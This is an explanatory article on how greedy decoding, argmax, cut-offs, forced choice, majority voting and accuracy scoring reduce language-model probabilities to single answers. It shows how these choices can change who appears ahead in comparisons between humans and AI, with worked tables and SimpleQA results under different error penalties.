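# How reducing probabilistic model outputs to single answers distorts human versus AI comparisons

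## What is lost when a probability is reported as one answer?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Researchers often compare these models with people by giving both the same exam questions, medical cases or survey items, then counting which does better or how often the two agree. Before counting, they usually reduce each side to one answer per question. This discards the probability the model assigned to every other answer. It may also discard people's hesitation, their "I don't know" responses, their judgments that two options are equal, and their disagreements with one another.

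A response distribution gives the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, or the share of a group of people who choose it, so it holds more information than a single answer. Two identical distributions can look very different after an analyst reduces them by different rules.

### How a model's probabilities become text

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, drawn from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. For each token $v$ the model computes a score $z_v$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

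$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

A language model supplies only a probability distribution over words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the output is the whole distribution and that choosing a word from it is a separate decision that needs its own rule.

Greedy decoding, the simplest such rule, always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided among the candidate words in proportion to their probabilities, where the dart is equally likely to land anywhere. If the longest piece belongs to a word with probability 0.45, the dart lands elsewhere 55% of the time, but greedy decoding picks that word every time. In the terms of *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), greedy decoding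 replaces the model's distribution with one that puts all the probability on a single token.

A setting called temperature allows a range of choices between sampling from the model's original probabilities and greedy decoding. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so lowering $T$ increases the largest probabilities and reduces the smallest. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Evaluators often choose temperature zero to make a run repeatable. Outputs still vary a little for technical reasons, such as the way providers batch requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union).

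Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so it can miss the most likely full answer. For example, a reply might open with "It" at probability 0.6 or "No" at 0.4. If the best continuation after "It" has probability 0.5 and the best one after "No" has 0.9, the full replies have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.36, but greedy decoding still starts with "It". Spelling variants cause a similar problem. If "Yes" has probability 0.45, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.25, greedy decoding picks "Yes" even though the two spellings of no total 0.55. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) avoid this by adding up the probabilities of variants such as "A", "A." and "a" before selecting the most likely answer.

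### Argmax, thresholds and forced choice

Reporting only the most probable answer from a fixed set is called argmax. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions with three options each, illustrates the usual procedure. The evaluators add up the log probabilities of each option's tokens and count the option with the highest total as the model's answer. They then report scores divided by the number of tokens, so that longer options are not penalized for their length. This adjustment can change the answer. A one-token option with probability 0.2 has a log score of −1.61. A four-token option whose tokens each have probability 0.6 loses on total score, at −2.04, but wins on score per token, at −0.51.

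This procedure needs access to the probabilities, which the makers of closed models often hide. Researchers then have to estimate the response distribution from the model's outputs. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes three ways to do this: ask the same question five times and count the answers, ask five paraphrases of it, or have the model write out a distribution such as 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes another, which is to request a string of 30 answers at once. These estimates can be coarse. Five answers, for example, give shares only in steps of 0.2, so they can't show a true share of 0.35. The methods may also disagree with one another, because repeated calls to a model may not reproduce the distribution it describes when asked (*Instruction-Tuned Language Models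 Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, 2026).

Thresholding turns a probability into yes or no by comparing it with a fixed cut-off. *Equivocal zones*, a page in the documentation of the statistics package tidymodels, gives an example that sorts cases into "good" and "poor" with a cut-off of 0.5. One case has a 0.367 probability of being good and another has 0.009, but both get the label "poor". The package also lets the user set a buffer around the cut-off and labels any case inside it "equivocal".

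The biostatistician Frank Harrell objects to cut-offs more generally in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), because a cut-off builds in a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, and that judgment belongs to whoever has to act. A doctor looking at a middling probability of disease may do best to order another test before deciding. Harrell accepts forced classification where one right answer exists and repeated trials give nearly the same result, as when software reads printed letters.

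Forced choice happens earlier, in the question itself, which requires one of the definite options and offers no "unsure", "neutral" or "tie". Some researchers use the term more loosely. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any instruction to pick exactly one option, even if "Tie" or "Maybe" is on the list. The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing models with people because it identifies the formats in which neither can give a middle answer.

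### One distribution, several reports

On a 100-item test, a model might give every item the same probabilities of 0.40 for yes, 0.35 for unsure and 0.25 for no. If 100 people each answer once, and 40 say yes, 35 say unsure and 25 say no, their response distribution is the same as the model's. The table shows what an analyst would record under different rules.

| What the analyst records | Yes | Unsure | No |
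|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, one answer each | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Model, one sample per item (expected) | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Model, sampled at temperature 0.5 (expected) | 46 | 36 | 18 |
| Model, sampled at temperature 0.1 (expected) | 79 | 21 | under 1 |
| Model, argmax | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, "yes" if its probability is at least 0.5, otherwise "no" | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Model, "unsure" removed, one sample per item (expected) | 62 | not offered | 38 |

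The model put a probability of 0.35 on "unsure" every time, but the argmax row hides this, so the model appears never to be unsure while people often are. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.60 here, and all of it comes from the reporting rule. Argmax and the 0.5 cut-off also disagree on every item, because "yes" is always the most likely answer but its probability never reaches 0.5.

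Small changes in probability can have large effects on the recorded answers under argmax. If "yes" narrowly leads "unsure" on each of 100 items, moving 0.03 of probability from "yes" to "unsure" can change the model's record from 100 yes to 100 unsure. With one sample per item, the same move would shift the expected count of each answer by three.

An analyst could also apply argmax to the people and report only their most common answer. Both sides would then be reported as "yes", which correctly shows that they are similar but hides that 60 of the 100 people said something else. The last row of the table also assumes that the 0.35 on "unsure" divides between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their existing probabilities. Real respondents who would have said "unsure" might instead all choose "no".

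### Three kinds of middle answer

"Unsure" is itself a loose label. People and models give at least three sorts of answer that fall between the definite options.

An abstention, such as "I don't know" or "there is not enough information", gives no answer and no sign of which way the respondent leans. A hedge, such as "probably yes" or "60%", gives both a lean and its strength. A tie is a judgement that two options are equally good or that neither is preferred. Under forced choice, a respondent who would have abstained has to guess. Forced choice keeps a hedger's lean but discards its strength, so 60% and 99% both become "yes". A respondent who saw a tie has to pick a side for no reason, and the record then shows a preference that did not exist.

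Ties and abstentions are easy to confuse. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, separates strict preference from indifference and from indecisiveness. If $a \succeq b$ means "$a$ is at least as good as $b$", a person is indifferent when both $a \succeq b$ and $b \succeq a$ hold, and the pair is incomparable when neither does. A small improvement to one option can show the difference. An extra £10 a year on one of two jobs should settle the choice for someone who holds them exactly equal, but someone who cannot compare them at all may be just as stuck as before.

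A comparison can also remain open only because information is missing. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) calls a question determined when the stated preferences imply an answer. For example, if $a$ is preferred to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is preferred to $c$. If the preferences don't mention $d$, the right reply to "is $a$ preferred to $d$?" is that the information does not settle it. Replying "they are equal" would be a mistake.

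A 50% hedge is different from a tie. Someone who is 50% sure that essay A is better and 50% sure that essay B is better expects one of them to be better, while someone certain of a tie gives both claims a probability of zero. Many rating forms don't distinguish the two. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes ties as judgements in which raters perceive no clear winner, which fits both a rater who finds two texts equal and one who cannot tell which is better.

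### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

When a group splits evenly between yes and no, every member may be certain, or every member may be tossing a mental coin. The shares look the same in both cases. Researchers can separate the two if they know each person's own probabilities $p_i$. The group's distribution $\bar p$ is the average of these. Let $H$ stand for entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 when all the probability sits on one answer and 1 bit for an even split between two. Then

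$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D(p_i \,\|\, \bar p)$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one person's probabilities lie from the group's. The first term is the average doubt within a person and the second is the disagreement between people. For two equal camps of certain people the terms are 0 and 1. For a roomful of coin-tossers they are 1 and 0.

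Most datasets hold one answer per person, which mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. Researchers therefore look for other signs of individual uncertainty. Moore and colleagues measure group uncertainty by the entropy of the group's answers and use average response time as a proxy for individual uncertainty. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses raters' own confidence, which it treats as a different kind of evidence from disagreement between raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the material (such as an ambiguous sentence), the task (such as unclear instructions) and the raters (their differing backgrounds, preferences and errors).

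It is not obvious whether a model's probabilities resemble the spread of answers in a crowd or one person's confidence. Training fits the model to text by many writers, and Aboulalaâ notes that a high probability in such a model marks text as typical, but not necessarily correct. A probability of 0.40 on "yes" might mirror a population in which 40% would say yes, or it might act like the confidence of one person with weak evidence. Comparing the probability with the share of people who say yes tests the first reading, and comparing it with an individual's stated confidence tests the second.

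### Where the reduction happens

Before a comparison is reported as a single figure, the answers have usually been reduced several times, often by different people.

Information can be lost first through the choice of answer options. Guerdan and colleagues contrast a yes/no question with one that lets raters select every answer they find reasonable. A rater who finds both answers reasonable must drop one in the yes/no version, and no later analysis can recover it. Adding a "Maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable, preserves that information. On the model's side, decoding can then remove a middle answer that the options did allow, as argmax did to "unsure" in the table.

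Someone then has to extract an answer from the text. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a second model, which returns the number of the chosen option or one of two special codes, one for a reply with no clear final answer and the other for a reply with several conflicting ones. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) instead reads yes or no from the probabilities of the first token, so a reply that opens "As an AI model I cannot..." begins with an invalid token and counts as neither answer. For human annotations, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, warn that a blank field differs from a judgement that a passage contains no emotion, and that blanks can be mistaken for disagreement.

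Aggregation merges answers from several raters, or from several attempts by one model. Human raters' answers are usually merged into a majority label, the answer most of them gave. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) points out that this is argmax again, applied to people. Vote shares preserve more, but Öhman and colleagues note that they still don't show which rater gave which answer. For repeated attempts, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* lists the choices in Inspect, its evaluation software. If a model gets a question right in three attempts out of five, its score is 0.6 using the mean, 1 using the most common score, and 0 using a rule that requires all five to be correct.

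According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, Inspect by default converts each verdict into points, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one, and 0 for a wrong or missing one. The conversion happens before the software computes its averages, and UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* says that it erases the "no answer" label. Whether a missing answer should score the same as a wrong one depends on how heavily errors should be penalized.

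The most common score is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. If "yes" is right on all 100 items in the example, the model scores 100% under argmax and the people score 40%, even though their distributions are identical. Accuracy also jumps at the cut-off, so raising the probability of the right answer from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the score on that item from zero to full marks. For this reason, Harrell calls accuracy a discontinuous score in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, and prefers scores that use the probabilities themselves.

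Calibration asks something else, whether stated confidence matches how often the answers prove right. Analysts commonly sort answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the number of all answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. If "yes" turns out to be right on 40 of the 100 items, the model that put 0.40 on it has an error of zero. An analyst who kept only the argmax answers would see a model that said yes 100 times and was wrong 60 times, with no confidence left on record to check.

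## When can the scoring change who is ahead?

Accuracy scoring gives "I don't know" no points, the same as a wrong answer, so a respondent who guesses can overtake one who knows more. Suppose a person knows the answers to 65 of 100 four-option questions and leaves the rest blank. A model knows 60 and guesses at random on the other 40, getting 10 of them right on average, so its expected score is 70 to the person's 65. If the scoring also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model's 30 expected wrong guesses would lower its expected score to 40, while the person's score would stay at 65.

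### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that under this kind of marking it is never best to abstain. Their proof covers any scheme in which every response earns 0 or 1 and every abstention earns 0. Let $p(a)$ be the probability, given what the respondent believes, that answer $a$ earns the point. The expected score for giving $a$ is

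$$1 \cdot p(a) + 0 \cdot (1 - p(a)) = p(a)$$

Some answer on the list must be right, so the values of $p(a)$ add up to at least 1. If the list is finite, at least one value is above zero. However unsure the respondent is, giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining always scores zero.

The same algebra justifies reporting a model's most probable answer (argmax) when an exam counts only right answers. A respondent who gives answer $a$ with probability $q(a)$ has an expected score of $\sum_a q(a)\,p(a)$. This is a weighted average of the $p(a)$, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With beliefs of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, always giving the first answer has an expected score of 0.40, while sampling in proportion to the beliefs gives $0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$. The right penalty for a mistake depends on the task. Kalai and colleagues point out that making up the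 meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the capacity limit of an elevator.

### Chow's rule

Now let a wrong answer cost $L$ points, while a right one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. If the respondent's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p - L(1 - p)$$

This is above zero when $p(1 + L) > L$, so the respondent should answer only if

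$$p > t = \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

This is Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from abstaining. This gives the same threshold if the loss is 1 for an error and $1/(1+L)$ for an abstention.

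A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 0.5, a penalty of 3 at 0.75, and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. The table applies the rule to a respondent whose chances of answering four questions correctly are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Questions worth answering | Expected score under Chow's rule | Expected score if all four are answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
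| 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.00 | −1.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 | −9.50 |

A small penalty for wrong answers still lets some respondents gain by guessing. On a four-option question, a penalty of 1/3 point makes a blind guess worth zero on average. But a respondent who can rule out one option has a 1/3 chance of being right, which is above the break-even probability of 0.25, so guessing raises their expected score.

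Exam designers can write the same incentive in other ways. Kalai and colleagues reward abstention instead of penalising errors, with 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses $1 - t$, 0 and $-t$, which makes the expected gain from answering simply $p - t$. At a threshold of 0.75, the three schemes give these points:

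| Scheme | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Abstention reward | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Expected gain of $p - t$ | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

Subtracting 0.75 from each entry in the second row gives the third, and multiplying the third by 4 gives the first. All three therefore rank respondents in the same order on any one exam.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule, like any threshold, ignores how far a probability lies from the cut-off. But unlike an arbitrary cut-off, Chow's follows from a stated penalty, so a reader who thinks errors deserve a larger penalty can work out the new threshold.

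The rule also depends on the respondent having the right value of $p$. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that the scoring supplies an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model estimates its own chance of success correctly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are off. In an extreme case, a model might put 0.60 on its favourite answer to every question and always be right. At a penalty of 3, it would abstain throughout and score zero, when answering would have earned full marks. Models can also answer too often. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) derives the same threshold and finds models that keep answering when the penalty makes abstaining the better choice.

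### The penalty at which two respondents swap places

Let $C$ be the share of questions a respondent gets right and $E$ the share the respondent gets wrong. The rest are abstentions. The average score per question is

$$S = C - L E$$

Two respondents are level when $C_1 - L E_1 = C_2 - L E_2$. Solving for the penalty gives

$$L^* = \frac{C_1 - C_2}{E_1 - E_2}$$

For example, a model answers all 100 questions on an exam, with 70 right and 30 wrong. A person answers 70 of them, with 60 right and 10 wrong. They swap places at $L^* = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5$.

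| Penalty $L$ | Model's total | Person's total | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 | Model |
| 0.5 | 55 | 55 | Neither |
| 1 | 40 | 50 | Person |
| 3 | −20 | 30 | Person |
| 9 | −200 | −30 | Person |

At a penalty of 9, someone who left the whole paper blank would beat both.

The crossover has a simple interpretation. The model gave 30 more answers than the person, and ended up with 10 more right and 20 more wrong. Its additional answers therefore paid off at a rate of one in three. A penalty of 0.5 corresponds to a threshold of $0.5/1.5$, which is also one in three. In general,

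$$t^* = \frac{C_1 - C_2}{(C_1 - C_2) + (E_1 - E_2)}$$

so the more talkative side stays ahead as long as its additional answers are right more often than the threshold demands.

Some comparisons have no crossover. The gap between the two scores is

$$S_1 - S_2 = (C_1 - C_2) + L(E_2 - E_1)$$

If respondent 1 has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, the first term is positive and the second can't be negative, so respondent 1 leads at every penalty. The formula for $L^*$ then gives a negative number, which would mean rewarding mistakes. A model with 75 right answers and 8 wrong ones would lead the person above by 15 points with no penalty, 17 with a penalty of 1, and 33 with a penalty of 9.

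An error penalty also can't change who is ahead when both sides answer every question. Then $E = 1 - C$ and the score becomes $(1 + L)C - L$, which always rises with $C$, so the penalty widens the gap but can't reverse it. The penalty also can't reverse the ranking when both sides leave the same number of blanks, because the side with more right answers then has fewer wrong ones. A reversal is therefore possible only if the side with more right answers also has more wrong answers, which means it answered more questions. An analyst can't repair a forced-choice exam by adding a penalty afterwards, because the answer sheets have no blanks and don't show which answers were guesses.

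Analysts should also be careful with $L^*$ when the two sides make nearly the same number of errors. If the person in the example had made 28 errors, the crossover would be at a penalty of 5, and one more error would move it to 10. On a 100-question exam, a difference of one error could easily be chance.

The formula treats the answer sheets as fixed, but a respondent who knew about the penalty might have answered differently. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states the penalty in the question. Suppose the model in the table had a 0.9 chance of being right on 60 questions and a 0.4 chance on the other 40, which gives the same expected total of 70. If it knew that the penalty was 3 and followed Chow's rule, it would skip those 40. Its expected score would then be $54 - 3 \times 6 = 36$, which puts it ahead of the person's 30 instead of 50 points behind. Knowing the penalty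 wouldn't change the person's answers if they had about the same chance, 60 in 70, of being right on every question they answered. At a penalty of 1, the model would get 48, just short of the person's 50. Rescoring an old exam under a new penalty therefore mixes up what respondents know with what they thought the rules were.

### Risk-coverage curves

An answer sheet with some blanks shows a respondent at one level of caution. If the respondent instead answers every question and gives a confidence for each answer, an analyst can work out the results at every level of caution. This is the usual approach in selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage as the share of cases the system accepts, and risk as its average loss on those cases. When each answer is either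 right or wrong, risk is the error rate among the answers given, $r = E/(C + E)$, where $C$ is the number of correct answers and $E$ the number of errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the ideal system as having a "dial" that controls its error rate. In practice the dial is a confidence threshold, and the system answers only when its confidence reaches it. Raising the threshold therefore lowers coverage, and plotting the error rate at each level of coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, even though it would lead to far more abstentions under Chow's rule.

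Two curves cross when one respondent makes fewer errors at high coverage and the other makes fewer at low coverage. For example, a model and a person both answer 100 questions and rank their answers by confidence:

| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Right among the 50 most confident answers | 42 | 48 |
| Right among the 50 least confident answers | 38 | 22 |
| Error rate at 50% coverage | 16% | 4% |
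| Error rate at 100% coverage | 20% | 30% |

If errors are spread evenly within each half, the curves cross at about 69% coverage. The model gets more questions right overall, but the person is much better at telling which answers to trust, and a test that reported only accuracy would hide that. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) similarly reports that, for systems that answer questions about images, higher accuracy tends to go with higher coverage at low error rates but doesn't guarantee it. Higher confidence can even go with lower accuracy. When *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) kept only one model's most confident answers, the model's accuracy fell sharply.

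The curves connect directly to the error penalty. At coverage $c$ and error rate $r$, the share right is $c(1 - r)$ and the share wrong is $cr$, so

$$S = c\,[1 - (1 + L)\,r]$$

If one side has a lower error rate than the other at every level of coverage, it can match whatever coverage the other side chooses and score higher by making fewer errors. No penalty can then change who is ahead, provided that both sides choose their coverage well. A side that answers too few or too many questions can still lose, even with the lower error rate at every level.

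When the curves cross, that guarantee no longer holds. In the example, for penalties between about 0.8 and 3.2, the model does best by answering every question, and the person does best by answering only the half they are more confident about. With a penalty of $L$, their totals are $80 - 20L$ and $48 - 2L$, which are equal when $L$ is about 1.8. The model leads 60 to 46 at a penalty of 1, and the person leads 42 to 20 at a penalty of 3.

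Users who find it hard to put a number on how bad an error is can instead set a maximum error rate and ask for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the fewest errors. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same type of strategy, which is to answer whenever the expected loss is below some cut-off. The choice of approach can still change whether the person or the model is ahead. A clinic that tolerates errors in 5% of answers could use the person for about half of the questions and could not use the model at all. An office that needs all 100 answers would do better with the model.

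Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. Franc and colleagues explain that this area is the expected error rate if someone picks the coverage at random, with every level equally likely. In the example the area is about 0.17 for the model and 0.12 for the person, so the summary favours the person even though the model is more accurate at full coverage. Few users choose their coverage at random. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) also objects that the area puts too much weight on high-confidence errors. A mistake on the most confident answer raises the error rate at every level of coverage, while a mistake on the least confident answer raises it only at full coverage.

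A person who leaves some questions blank but states no confidence supplies an error rate at only one level of coverage. An analyst can fairly compare it with a model's error rate at the same coverage, but can't tell how the person would have done with more or fewer blanks.

### How majority voting changes accuracy

Evaluators often ask a model the same question many times and report the most common answer, a procedure called self-consistency. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that, with enough independent samples, this majority vote returns the model's most probable answer, so it gives the same result as argmax but takes longer.

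Scoring only a model's most probable answer (argmax) can make the model look much better or much worse than its individual answers. If the right answer has probability 0.60 on every question, a single sample scores 60% on average and argmax scores 100%. If the right answer has probability 0.40 on every question and one wrong answer has 0.45, a single sample scores 40% on average and argmax scores 0%. The table shows how the vote's score moves between the single-sample and argmax scores, with ties broken at random.

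| Samples per question | Right 0.60, wrong 0.40 | Right 0.40, wrong 0.45, another wrong answer 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 41% |
| 101 | 98% | 29% |
| 1,001 | over 99% | 4% |
| Argmax | 100% | 0% |

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes voting as a "mode amplifier" because it makes the most common answer more likely to win, whether that answer is right or wrong. The narrower the lead, the more samples this takes, which is why the second column changes so slowly. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that a right answer can win with 20% of the votes if the wrong answers all differ from one another.

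Argmax raises the score from 60% to 100% here because the model is badly underconfident. It produces its most probable answer only 60% of the time, yet that answer is always right. If the model were calibrated, answers it produced 60% of the time would be right on 60% of questions, and argmax would score only 60%. This is consistent with the earlier result that an answer with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p$, because that $p$ was the degree of belief that the answer is right, while the 0.60 here is how often the model produces it.

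Real exams mix easy and hard questions. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Three models with the same single-sample accuracy can therefore have very different accuracies under voting. The table assumes one right and one wrong possible answer per question.

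| Chance of a right answer on 100 questions | Single sample | Vote with many samples | Right twice in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 on all 100 | 60% | 100% | 36% |
| 1 on 60, 0 on 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.90 on 40, 0.40 on 60 | 60% | 40% | 42% |

A person who scores 70% would beat all three models on single samples but lose to the first if the evaluator used a vote. This can't be predicted from average accuracy alone. The last column helps somewhat, because a model whose two answers are nearly always both right or both wrong has little to gain from voting. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses this kind of information, the average chance of success and its spread across questions, to set upper and lower limits on the gain from voting.

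*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that taking more samples raises accuracy on easy questions and lowers it on hard ones, so overall accuracy can rise at first and then fall. The evaluator's choice of how many samples to take could therefore change whether the human or the model is ahead.

A more generous rule counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt has a 0.40 chance of being right, five independent attempts include at least one right answer 92% of the time, since $1 - 0.6^5 = 0.92$. The same model scores 0%, 40% or 92%, depending on whether the evaluator uses argmax, one sample or the best of five. Bay and Yearick note that the 92% figure is useful only where something can recognise the right answer, such as a test suite for computer code; most settings have no such check.

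People's scores rise in the same way when researchers pool their answers. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) concerns votes between two options, one of which is right. If voters judge independently and are all equally likely to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision when that probability is above one half, and less likely when it is below. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the theorem to more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* stresses that groups outperform individuals only in suitable circumstances. If many people share a misconception, for instance, a larger group is more likely to endorse it.

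Comparing a model's vote with individual people can make one side look better even when both have the same response probabilities. If 101 people each have an independent 0.60 chance of being right on every two-option question, and a model has the same probabilities, the average person scores 60% and the model's vote over 101 samples scores 98%. A vote among the 101 people would also score 98%, so the model's higher score doesn't show that it knows more. In the 0.40 and 0.45 case, the model looks worse, because the average person scores 40% and the model's argmax scores 0%, although their response distributions are identical. To compare what the two sides know, an analyst should compare one model sample with one person, or a model vote with a human vote of the same size.

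Some published comparisons reduce a model's outputs in several steps. *Aviary* (2024), which trains AI agents on scientific tasks, discards the runs in which an agent was unsure or failed. It then takes a majority vote of the rest, which removes the minority answers, and compares the result with human performance.

Comparing a model's vote with one person's answer is reasonable when the goal is to decide which to use. A clinic can sample a model 101 times for each patient but can't consult 101 doctors, so its real choice may be between the vote and a single doctor. The result then describes two ways of getting an answer, and the number of attempts is part of each.

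## What do tests that allow "I don't know" show?

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not answered, so an analyst can apply any error penalty afterwards. Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to the OpenAI models GPT-5-mini and o4-mini without stating how wrong answers would be scored.

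| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy, o4-mini leads by 4.6 points. It also makes 56 points more errors, so the crossover formula gives

$$L^* = \frac{20.6 - 16.0}{76.8 - 20.8} \approx 0.08$$

and a penalty of about a twelfth of a point per error is enough to reverse the order. Put differently, o4-mini answered about 61 more questions in every hundred than GPT-5-mini, and got fewer than 5 more right. Only someone who wants an answer even when it has an 8% chance of being right should prefer o4-mini. At a penalty of 1 the scores are −4.8 and −56.2, and a blank answer sheet would beat both. An earlier run in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) showed the same pattern with a smaller accuracy gap, 24% against 22%, which puts the crossover at about 0.04.

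Kalai and colleagues then reran the test, telling both models that only correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's unanswered share fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy was now higher than the other model's, 21.8% to 20.2%, and its error rate was lower, 76.7% to 79.3%, so under these instructions it scores higher whatever the penalty for wrong answers. The original accuracy ranking had more to do with how each model behaved without stated scoring rules than with which model knew more.

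The second run also gives a rough idea of how well GPT-5-mini's blanks matched the questions it would have got wrong. It gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions and gained about 6 correct ones, a success rate of 9% on the additional answers. In the first run, 43% of its answers were right.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The instruction to guess was an open rubric, with the scoring stated in the question. Kalai and colleagues also wrote versions that give credit for abstaining, such as 75% credit for a threshold of 0.75. In a small trial, the equivalent version that penalizes errors gave similar results.

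They used this format to test whether a benchmark would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing false answers. The model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". When the question includes a rule that abstaining earns no points, the model picks the better of its two answers instead.

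The table gives average SimpleQA scores for four models that were among the most advanced when Kalai and colleagues tested them in February 2026.

| Model | Not told the rules, penalty 0 | Not told, penalty 1 | Told, penalty 0 | Told, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
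| GPT-5, with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4, with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for all four models, so a developer who looked only at that column would drop the check. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which the check cut from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. The check raises a model's score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.4 for Grok 4, 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.2 for GPT-5.

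Once the models are given the rules, the check helps in every case, even with no penalty. Without a penalty, the gain is only one or two points, and some improvement is unsurprising because the check runs the model three times per question instead of once.

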